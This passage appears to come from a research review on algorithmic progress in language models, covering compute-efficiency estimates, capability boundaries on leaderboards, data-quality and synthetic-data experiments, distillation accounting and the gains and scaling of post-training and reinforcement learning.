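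Comparing individual models avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls two- to fivefold a year. Its overall best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The evidence supports a fall of several-fold a year, but not a more exact figure.

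### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, even though their designs have a lot in common. Better training data may explain part of such a gap. Some improvements may also save a larger share of compute in larger models.

The yearly rates above don't account for changes in the scaling law's exponents. Ho and colleagues tried letting the exponents change over time and judged the effect negligible. But newer models in the historical data also tend to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate a steeper scaling law from steady improvement.

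In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The largest model had 29 million parameters. They removed later improvements from the Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

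All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. A Transformer needs about 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3. At a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute, the saving was 29-fold.

A new design's compute saving grows with scale when its scaling law is steeper than the old design's. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute. To match the new design's loss, the old design then needs more compute by a factor that grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1). If q is 1.35 times p, every tenfold increase in the new design's compute makes this factor 2.2 times larger.

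Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. With that ratio of exponents, this growth would raise the factor by about 64% a year even without new inventions. The ratio was chosen to roughly match a calculation by Gundlach and colleagues for a series of modern mixture-of-experts models that differ only in scale. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary dense Transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

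The same team extrapolated its results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, better balance between parameters and data, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the gain comes from the first two changes, which depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

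This is a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, but when they vary the difference in exponents by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. They also relied on other studies for the effect of better data.

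*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless says it has been conclusively shown that progress has favoured large scales. That claim is too strong for such small experiments, but other work suggests the effect runs in that direction. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports, based on a literature review and small tests, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

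If the large-scale gains are real, the 22,000-fold figure greatly overstates how much better algorithms have helped small models. Compute would also matter more than it used to, because each tenfold increase would lower loss by more than it did with LSTMs. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change over time in the effect of compute on MMLU-Pro scores. Their sample begins in October 2022, after researchers had published both scale-dependent changes, so this finding doesn't contradict the experiments.

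### The best scores for a given amount of compute

Zhang and colleagues estimate what they call a capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models at a given amount of pre-training compute exceed. Their main data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They describe the boundary with an S-curve:

boundary score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The curve starts at y₀ and can rise by at most L. The slope β can't be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows.

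The researchers' curve follows the top of the scores, rather than the middle as an ordinary fit would. They penalise a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it, so the total penalty is lowest when about 2% of models lie above the curve.

Using the highest score at each level of compute would be simpler, but one odd model could then set the boundary. For example, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%.

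At 10^24 FLOP, the estimated boundary is 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. To test whether such estimates hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. If the boundary hasn't moved, 98% of the later models should score at or below it.

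On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multistep reasoning), the share of later models that scored at or below the old boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. On MATH Level 5, more later models beat the boundary than expected, especially in the first test. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly, showed a smaller shift.

An error below 2 points is only limited evidence that the boundary is accurate. The boundary is meant to have 98% of models below it, and that share can't exceed 100%, so a boundary set far too high is still off by only 2 points. The test can detect that the boundary has moved up since it was estimated, but it can hardly detect that the estimate was too high to begin with.

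A flat line that ignored compute had an average coverage error of 3.6 points across the six tasks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. The flat line did fairly well because most models with little compute fall below it. The fitting penalty is a somewhat better comparison because it also counts each model's distance from the line, and it was about a fifth lower for the S-curve on later models. Compute therefore helps predict the best scores, but by less than the S-curve's small coverage errors suggest.

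The researchers also ran a check over a longer period, testing about 2,400 more open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. On most tasks, the boundaries fitted to leaderboard data still lay above these models' best scores. Mathematics was again the main exception. The boundary there rose mostly for models trained with more compute, with little sign of improvement for those trained with less. Gains that depend on scale would produce this pattern, but so would improvements in post-training that help strong base models most.

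### How both findings can be true

Algorithmic progress is hard to detect over three months. At a rate of threefold a year, it has the same effect in that time as using only 1.3 times as much compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models from the same developer and period typically differ by a factor of about four in how efficiently they use compute. If that variation follows a bell curve, three months of progress would raise the share of new models above the old boundary from 2% to about 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues would still count this as an error within 2 points.

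| Assumed yearly fall in compute | Worth of one quarter's progress | New models above the old boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0-fold | 2.0% |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.2% |
| 6-fold | 1.6-fold | 4.2% |
| 16-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.0% |
| 60-fold | 2.8-fold | 9.4% |

The quarterly tests are therefore evidence against very rapid progress among the best open-weight models, but they can't distinguish threefold progress a year from none. The test that starts from the earliest period covers a longer gap, because that period reaches back to 2022. But many of the models in that period were recent too. At least 167 used Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024.

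Many later models are also built on these older bases. In the first quarter of 2025, 197 leaderboard entries still used Llama 3 8B. A new fine-tuned version can reflect progress in post-training, but not pre-training progress made after its base model came out. The 809-model regression also showed no further shared progress on MMLU-Pro after mid-2024, but this isn't independent confirmation because both studies drew mainly on the same leaderboard.

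The two kinds of estimate also track different AI models. An average can rise because weaker developers catch up, even if the best scores stay the same. MIRI's lines move when a single unusually efficient model appears, whereas the 98th-percentile fit gives that model little weight until others match it. Catch-up progress can therefore be rapid while the boundary stays nearly fixed.

The results for parameter count differ from those for compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate model of the boundary to parameter counts and release dates. Between the start of their data in 2022 and the end in 2026, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro.

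Models of the same size also now get far more training. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, the number used for GPT-3, takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Training it on 36 trillion tokens, the number used for Qwen3-8B, takes 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 120 times as much. The slope from the 809-model study implies that this increase alone would add about 1.6 to the log-odds of an MMLU-Pro score. The boundary's rise from 0.15 to 0.52 is a gain of 1.8 in log-odds.

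The comparison is rough, because the slope describes typical models rather than the best ones, and adding tokens to a small model eventually brings smaller returns. Still, most of the improvement on MMLU-Pro could come from extra compute that the parameter count doesn't reflect. The gain on MATH Level 5 is 6.2 in log-odds, and extra tokens would explain only about half of it even if compute mattered twice as much for mathematics. Better training methods or data must therefore have contributed a great deal.

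### Hooker's case against relying on scale

The AI researcher Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questioned whether a model's risks change at a particular level of compute. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues more broadly that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing rapidly. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her examples of smaller models outperforming larger ones: Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plots two years of Open LLM Leaderboard results and finds that such cases are part of a trend. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss.

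Parameter counts make some of these reversals look larger than they are. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it used only about five times as much training compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, with 3.5 trillion tokens). BLOOM 176B was trained on about 366 billion tokens and used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the total for Llama 3 8B. Falcon is the better example for Hooker's argument, since a newer model outperformed it with less compute.

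Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's leaderboard analysis by counting how many models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model released so far. This happened often on MATH Level 5, but much less often on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which require more knowledge. Hooker had used an earlier version of the leaderboard with older tests. Extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any of those tests except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the others were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

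Larger models still have an advantage over smaller ones of the same date on the newer tests too. In the statistical model of parameter counts and dates, the effect of size on the log-odds of the boundary score roughly tripled on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from zero to 0.47. The early figures are hard to interpret because most models then scored so low that size could make little difference, but the later figures are clearly positive.

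Other results from the same study support Hooker's view that compute is an unreliable guide to particular skills. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six leaderboard scores to three components that captured about 95% of the variation, but only the first component rose clearly with compute. Among leading models, including closed ones, the boundary on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but the boundaries on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition did not. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models could hide a real trend on the two mathematics tests, though they did not hide the one on GPQA Diamond.

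Hooker's argument is strongest against fixed compute thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. If it falls by a factor of six, the same result will take about 4.6 × 10^22. Larger training runs can still produce better models than smaller ones during that time, while models far below the threshold gain abilities that once required crossing it.

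## Experiments on data quality and distillation

Studies of released models attribute large differences in score to the training recipe, but experiments can isolate the effect of one part of the recipe, the data. Researchers train the same model on the same number of tokens and change only the text, so every run uses the same compute. In the best-documented comparisons, switching to better text improves scores about as much as increasing compute by a factor of roughly two to eight.

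### Equal compute, different text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a standard way to compare training datasets. It provides 240 trillion tokens of raw web text, which teams can filter or mix with other sources. Every team then uses the same training code and settings at one of five scales, from 412 million parameters (2.0 × 10^19 FLOP) to 6.9 billion (1.1 × 10^22 FLOP). Each model is evaluated on 53 tests. The main average, called Core, covers 22 of these that give steady results even for small models, with scores rescaled so that guessing gets zero.

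Li and colleagues' best method used a simple classifier to score web pages and kept the top-scoring 10%. They trained the classifier to recognise text resembling answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. A model trained on the selected pages with 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP had a Core score of 41.0. When the classifier used Wikipedia as its example of good text instead, the score was only 35.7, within the range of four older corpora (34.2 to 36.9).

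They named the finished dataset DCLM-Baseline and compared it with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, using models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Training text | Training compute (FLOP) | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 5.7 × 10^21 | 38.7 | 26.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.1 × 10^22 | 41.9 | 37.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 5.7 × 10^21 | 44.1 | 38.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.1 × 10^22 | 48.9 | 50.8% |

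At the larger budget, the better data raises MMLU by 13.5 points. Doubling compute on FineWeb-Edu raises it by 11, so the better data helps only slightly more than doubling compute. On Core, the better data adds 7 points, while doubling compute on FineWeb-Edu adds only 3.2. If that trend continued, FineWeb-Edu would need about three to five times the compute to match the better data on Core. This estimate is rough because two runs per corpus can't establish a trend.

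Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. The classifier may still favour text that resembles test questions, because its examples of good text were mostly questions with answers or explanations. That would give the model some of the practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found valuable.

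Comparisons with commercial models give larger factors, but those factors reflect more than data quality. A longer run, on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored 63.7% on MMLU, against 66.2% for Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the ratio that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute, so part of the factor comes from Meta's choice of model size. One of Li and colleagues' models also beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points on MMLU with a seventh of the compute, but its average across all 53 tests was 2.3 points lower.

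### Choosing data with small runs

Few developers have enough compute to test every dataset on a full-size model. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data and found that results for a 412-million-parameter model had a correlation of 0.84 with those for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 285 times as much compute. The correlation was 0.98 when the smaller model had 2.8 billion parameters.

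In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on a larger scale. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 corpora, 14 sizes and three random starting points, and checked whether results from small models could predict which of two corpora would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better corpus for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, using roughly 2% of the larger models' compute. Eight methods of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the same compute. Some errors probably involved corpora that were nearly tied, since repeated runs on the same data could vary by up to 2 points.

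The compute needed to choose reliably between training corpora varied greatly from test to test. Runs with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute were informative for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but BoolQ results were close to useless until the models reached full size. Small models solved almost none of the programming problems, but the probability they gave to correct solutions identified the better corpus about 80% of the time. Scoring models by this probability instead of by problems solved didn't help on mathematics.

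Training on every dataset with the same settings can also favour one dataset over another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM-Baseline and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM-Baseline produced a better model at one learning rate but a worse one at a slightly higher rate. When the small model was trained at a very low learning rate, its ranking of 23 datasets agreed closely with that of a fully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues had found that data improvements were largely independent of training settings. Both results can hold if changing the settings mainly reorders datasets of similar quality.

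Larger models may also learn from text that small models can't use. In *BLADE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3% when trained on randomly chosen text, 37.2% when trained on text selected with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and 43.8% when trained on text selected with the larger model itself. Selecting with the small model therefore produced less than half the gain of selecting with the larger one.

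Strict filters also leave less text, so a full-size run may have to repeat it many times, while a small run would have enough without repeating any. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, describes fixing this mismatch by shrinking the dataset for each small run so that the model repeats the text as often as the full-size model would.

Public corpora have continued to improve. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that a model trained on 200 billion tokens of its corpus scored 48.1% on average, 1.8 points above DCLM-Baseline. That is a modest gain after two years, although CuraWeb led Dolma 3, another recent corpus, by 6.6 points on MMLU.

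### How data changes the link between loss and scores

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines how well a model does on tests once its loss on general text is known. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (versions of models saved during training) and fitted curves of this form:

test loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

Test loss is the model's error in predicting the correct answers to test questions. E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on general text and on the tests, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. This study is the basis for Lourie, Cho and colleagues' view that models with the same loss have about the same abilities. Changing the pre-training data moved the curve a lot, but even replacing a Llama-style Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, hardly moved it.

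The models below all have 417 million parameters and were each trained on about 8 billion tokens, using roughly 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Pile is a collection of web pages, papers, code and other text, used here without its copyrighted parts.

| Training text | Loss on general text | Average test loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
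| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same compute and the same general loss, but very different test losses. The Pile model has the lowest general loss but does worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model. Most of the difference between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag. However, the MMLU figure is unstable (a 365-million-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu had an MMLU loss of 3.52), so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

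Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured their models' loss on correct answers, not accuracy, and some of the models never beat chance on the harder tests. Even so, their finding means that developers can use loss to rank models that share training data, but that it is a poor way to rank datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise reports that small models' loss on generic text correlates poorly with later test scores. Lourie and colleagues expect research on data to need different small-scale methods from research on model design.

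Reflection AI uses loss to convert a data improvement into a compute factor, based on how much compute the old data would need to reach the loss achieved with the new data. It treats changes below 5% as noise. With the C4 constants from the scaling law above, a 5% fall in reducible loss would be equivalent to using 1.34 times as much compute. Reflection AI also requires that a change doesn't lower test scores, which is sensible because loss and test scores can be only loosely connected.

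### Synthetic text and the Phi models

Microsoft's Phi models made synthetic training text well known. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, early Phi models with fewer than 2 billion parameters outperformed models up to ten times larger. In tests by Li and colleagues, the later 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 averaged 57.9 over all 53 tasks, compared with 50.5 for Qwen-2 7B and 46.3 for Llama 3 8B. Post-training could account for some of that lead.

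Phi-3 was less impressive on MMLU, which depends heavily on academic knowledge. It scored 69.9%, behind Qwen-2's 71.9%. One comparison is weak evidence, but the method could plausibly leave gaps in a model's knowledge. *BeyondWeb* warns that text a model writes from scratch can lack variety, leave out whole subjects and include invented facts.

Models trained on synthetic text could score highly because the text teaches more clearly or because it tunes them narrowly to the kinds of question found on tests. DatologyAI found some support for the first explanation. Training on summaries of web pages worked as well as training on Cosmopedia, an open corpus of textbooks and stories written by a model, which suggests that packing more information into each token provides much of the benefit. Matching the style of the text to the model's eventual use also raised scores, but this gain levelled off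 quickly as the share of conversational text grew. These results don't settle which explanation applies to Phi. Microsoft hasn't released Phi-3's training data, so outsiders can't train an ordinary model on it with equal compute and test how well the gains hold up on unfamiliar tasks.

DatologyAI's method has a model rephrase existing web pages, for example as questions and answers. An 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens of the resulting data to match the score it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered corpus, which is a 7.7-fold reduction. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth, a strong synthetic corpus, the reduction was 2.7-fold. DatologyAI sells data curation, so independent replication would be valuable.

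These factors leave out the compute used for rephrasing, which needn't be large. Training an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 48 billion FLOP per token. A rephrasing model with 3 billion parameters, which DatologyAI found nearly as good as a larger one, takes about 6 billion FLOP for each token it reads and 6 billion for each token it writes. If 40% of the training text is synthetic, rephrasing adds about a tenth to the total. *RePro* (2025) estimates that rephrasing can reduce the amount of original web text needed by a factor of two to three, though this saves text rather than compute.

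### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In the classic form of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney, so the student also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Developers can instead train the student on text generated by the teacher, as DeepSeek did with R1 as the teacher.

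Suppose a developer distils an 8-billion-parameter student from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, using 1 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the teacher over the same text takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The teacher's original training, on 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose also that distillation raises the student's MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, from 30% to 40% (invented figures), a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. With the slope of 0.789 from the 809-model study, ordinary training would need 3.6 times the student's compute to reach the same score. The last column shows the compute that ordinary training would need divided by the compute counted for the student.

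| Compute counted | Total (FLOP) | Apparent efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10^22 | 3.6 |
| Plus running the teacher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 0.9 |
| Plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 8.2 × 10^23 | 0.2 |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 6.5 × 10^24 | 0.03 |

The student model looks 3.6 times as efficient as an ordinary model, but the advantage disappears once the compute used to run the teacher is included. Dividing the teacher's training compute among ten students still leaves each one looking inefficient. Distillation may still be a good use of compute for a developer that already has the teacher and wants a model that needs little compute to run.

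Running the teacher adds proportionally less compute when the teacher is closer in size to the student. DistilBERT has only 40% fewer parameters than BERT, according to Epoch AI, and took 3% of BERT's compute to train. If that 3% covers only the student's own training, running BERT over the same text would increase it by a little over half. That would cut DistilBERT's apparent efficiency from about 33 times BERT's to about 21 times.

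How far a distilled model scores above the trend for its listed compute depends on its teacher model, but the data rarely include information about the teacher. A gain equivalent to using 3.6 times as much compute would be about one standard deviation of the unexplained variation among major developers' models in the 809-model study.

### How much better data is worth, and for which tasks

The factor of 7.7 compares a heavily processed corpus with a lightly filtered one, and serious competitors' corpora would probably differ less. Comparisons with stronger alternatives mostly gave factors between two and five. Among major developers' models, the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times the 10th. The measured differences in data could therefore explain a substantial part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

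Better data improves scores least on tests of everyday common sense. When DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, replacing RedPajama with its own data raised the ARC Easy score from 55.9% to 70.7%. Scores rose only from 71.3% to 75.0% on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, and from 53.9% to 56.0% on WinoGrande. WinoGrande scores also rise slowly with compute at this scale, so the small gain doesn't show that data matters less than compute. The general-purpose models with similar compute in Ruan and colleagues' data show the same pattern, as their scores differ much less on HellaSwag than on MMLU.

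The gain in MMLU scores from better data depends on the question format. DatologyAI used the cloze format, which has no lettered options, and its data added only 4 points. Li and colleagues reported much larger gains, but from starting scores near chance, so part of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

Better general web text doesn't necessarily make a model better at programming or mathematics. Li and colleagues added specialised data, but their final model remained relatively weak at both, which they attribute to their focus on language understanding. Filters designed for ordinary prose can also remove text that models need to learn technical skills. Reflection AI calculated that a widely used set of such filters would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its curated web data for code, mathematics and science.

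## Models built on the same pretrained base

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training. The effect is easy to see with open-weight releases because many teams start from the same base model. Every model built on Llama 3 8B has the same pre-training data and compute, so a formula that uses only pre-training compute predicts the same score for all of them. Any differences in their actual scores must come from later work or from noise in the test.

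Comparing models built on the same pretrained base is a useful natural experiment, but it has flaws. Teams choose which base to work on, some train on text generated by much stronger models, and many don't report how much compute they added.

### What post-training adds on different tests

Zhang and colleagues compared official base models on the Open LLM Leaderboard with the capability boundary they had estimated for post-trained models. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and on IFEval, the test of following instructions exactly. The IFEval boundary at 10^24 FLOP is 83%. Zhang and colleagues also subtracted each base model's score from the best score among its post-trained versions. These gains were largest on IFEval and MATH Level 5, and much smaller on the other four tests.

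A likely reason is that MMLU-Pro depends on knowledge, which a model gets mostly from pre-training. Pre-training does less to teach a model to follow instructions. It teaches the model to continue a text, so a base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, even if it could have answered.

The best version of a base model isn't typical. Llama 3 8B had 633 leaderboard entries over the four periods that Zhang and colleagues studied, and the best of those scores will partly reflect luck or tuning for that test.

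They also found that base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than it predicts a base model's raw accuracy. Part of this contrast comes from their method. A boundary based on many models smooths out the oddities of any one, and their formula doesn't allow the boundary to fall.

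Training on the test task could also explain some of these gains. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments, it accounted for most of newer models' lead on MMLU. MATH Level 5 and IFEval are easy to train for because a program can check a numerical answer or a word limit.

Leaked questions are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for them by comparing models' scores on the older MATH-500 test and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. If both scores follow S-curves in compute, their log-odds should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other. Models released after the AIME 2025 questions became public would score higher on AIME than that line predicts if they had trained on those questions. Among 90 models, the later ones scored slightly higher than predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). Training on competition mathematics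 in general would probably raise both scores, so this check can't rule out training on the test task.

### Early estimates in units of compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the gains from post-training and better prompting as equivalent increases in training compute. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which an unimproved model's training compute would have to increase for it to reach the same score. They used other teams' published results. The table gives some of their estimates.

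| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on a set of language tasks | None | 5–50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Training to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
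| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of these figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but there wasn't enough data to determine how much more.

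The compute-equivalent gain of 3,900 is for following instructions, and it doesn't mean the model is as capable in general as one trained with 3,900 times the compute. A compute-equivalent gain depends on how much a technique raises the score and on how strongly the score responds to training compute. If the score responds half as strongly, the same improvement gives the square of the original gain, so a gain of 10 becomes 100. More pre-training does little to make a model follow instructions, so even a moderate improvement there is equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

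These estimates describe models from the GPT-3 era. Several of the techniques have since become standard, so applying them to a current model would add much less. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't determine how far the gains combine, or whether they grow or shrink as models get larger.

### One base before and after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-known pair of models with a shared base, but a smaller academic experiment gives enough detail to estimate the added compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem, and each answer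 could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

That makes 1.64 million answers, or 2.7 × 10^10 tokens if every answer reached the maximum length. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total for 14 billion parameters is about 3.0 × 10^21 FLOP. The true figure is probably lower because many answers would have been shorter, although extra passes to recalculate probabilities could raise it. If Alibaba pre-trained this model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3-8B, pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the reinforcement learning added roughly 0.1% to that.

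Afterwards, the model's single-attempt success rate on BoxNet, a planning task outside its training data, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. This is a large gain for so little compute, but it isn't typical. When Cheng and colleagues used the same problems to train a Gemma model, its single-attempt success rate on BoxNet fell. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

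When later training improves scores with so little compute, it may be teaching new abilities or only bringing out ones that the base model already had. If it only brings them out, pre-training compute still limits what a model can do, even when the base model's own score is low. Zhang and colleagues cite *Quantifying elicitation of latent capabilities in language models*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), for the view that post-training often brings out latent abilities, which makes scores vary widely at similar compute. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate the two cases and argues that capability evaluations need this distinction.

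One way to look for latent abilities is to let a model try each problem many times. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. Reinforcement learning might turn that rare success into a common one without adding a new ability.

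In Cheng and colleagues' results, training most often raised the success rate on one attempt and lowered it over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This suggests that training made the model more reliable on some problems but less likely to find rare solutions to others. The Qwen model showed the opposite pattern on BoxNet, where its success rate over 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Even this doesn't prove that the model learned something new, because Cheng and colleagues show with a simplified mathematical model that changing how often an AI model uses its existing strategies can produce either pattern.

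They also compared the strategies in the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But 16 answers are too few to establish that a strategy is new, because a strategy that the base model used in 5% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time.

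### How the gains from reinforcement learning scale

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how performance changes as reinforcement learning continues on a fixed base. They fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R is the average share of attempts that succeed. R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

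The longest run used a model with 8 billion parameters and 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the part between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645 and a B of 1.70. The run then levelled off near 0.65, well within the error margin of 0.02 estimated from three repeated runs. With this value of B, a model has made 50% of its possible gain at C_mid, 76% at twice that compute, 91% at four times and 98% at ten times. Another tenfold increase would add less than 2% of the possible gain.

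The predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered that prediction to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645.

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the base model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so researchers who compare short runs can pick the wrong method unless they fit the whole curve.

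The base model mattered too. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute, and it had a much higher performance ceiling. A larger base seems to make later training more productive, though the two models also differ in design and pre-training data.

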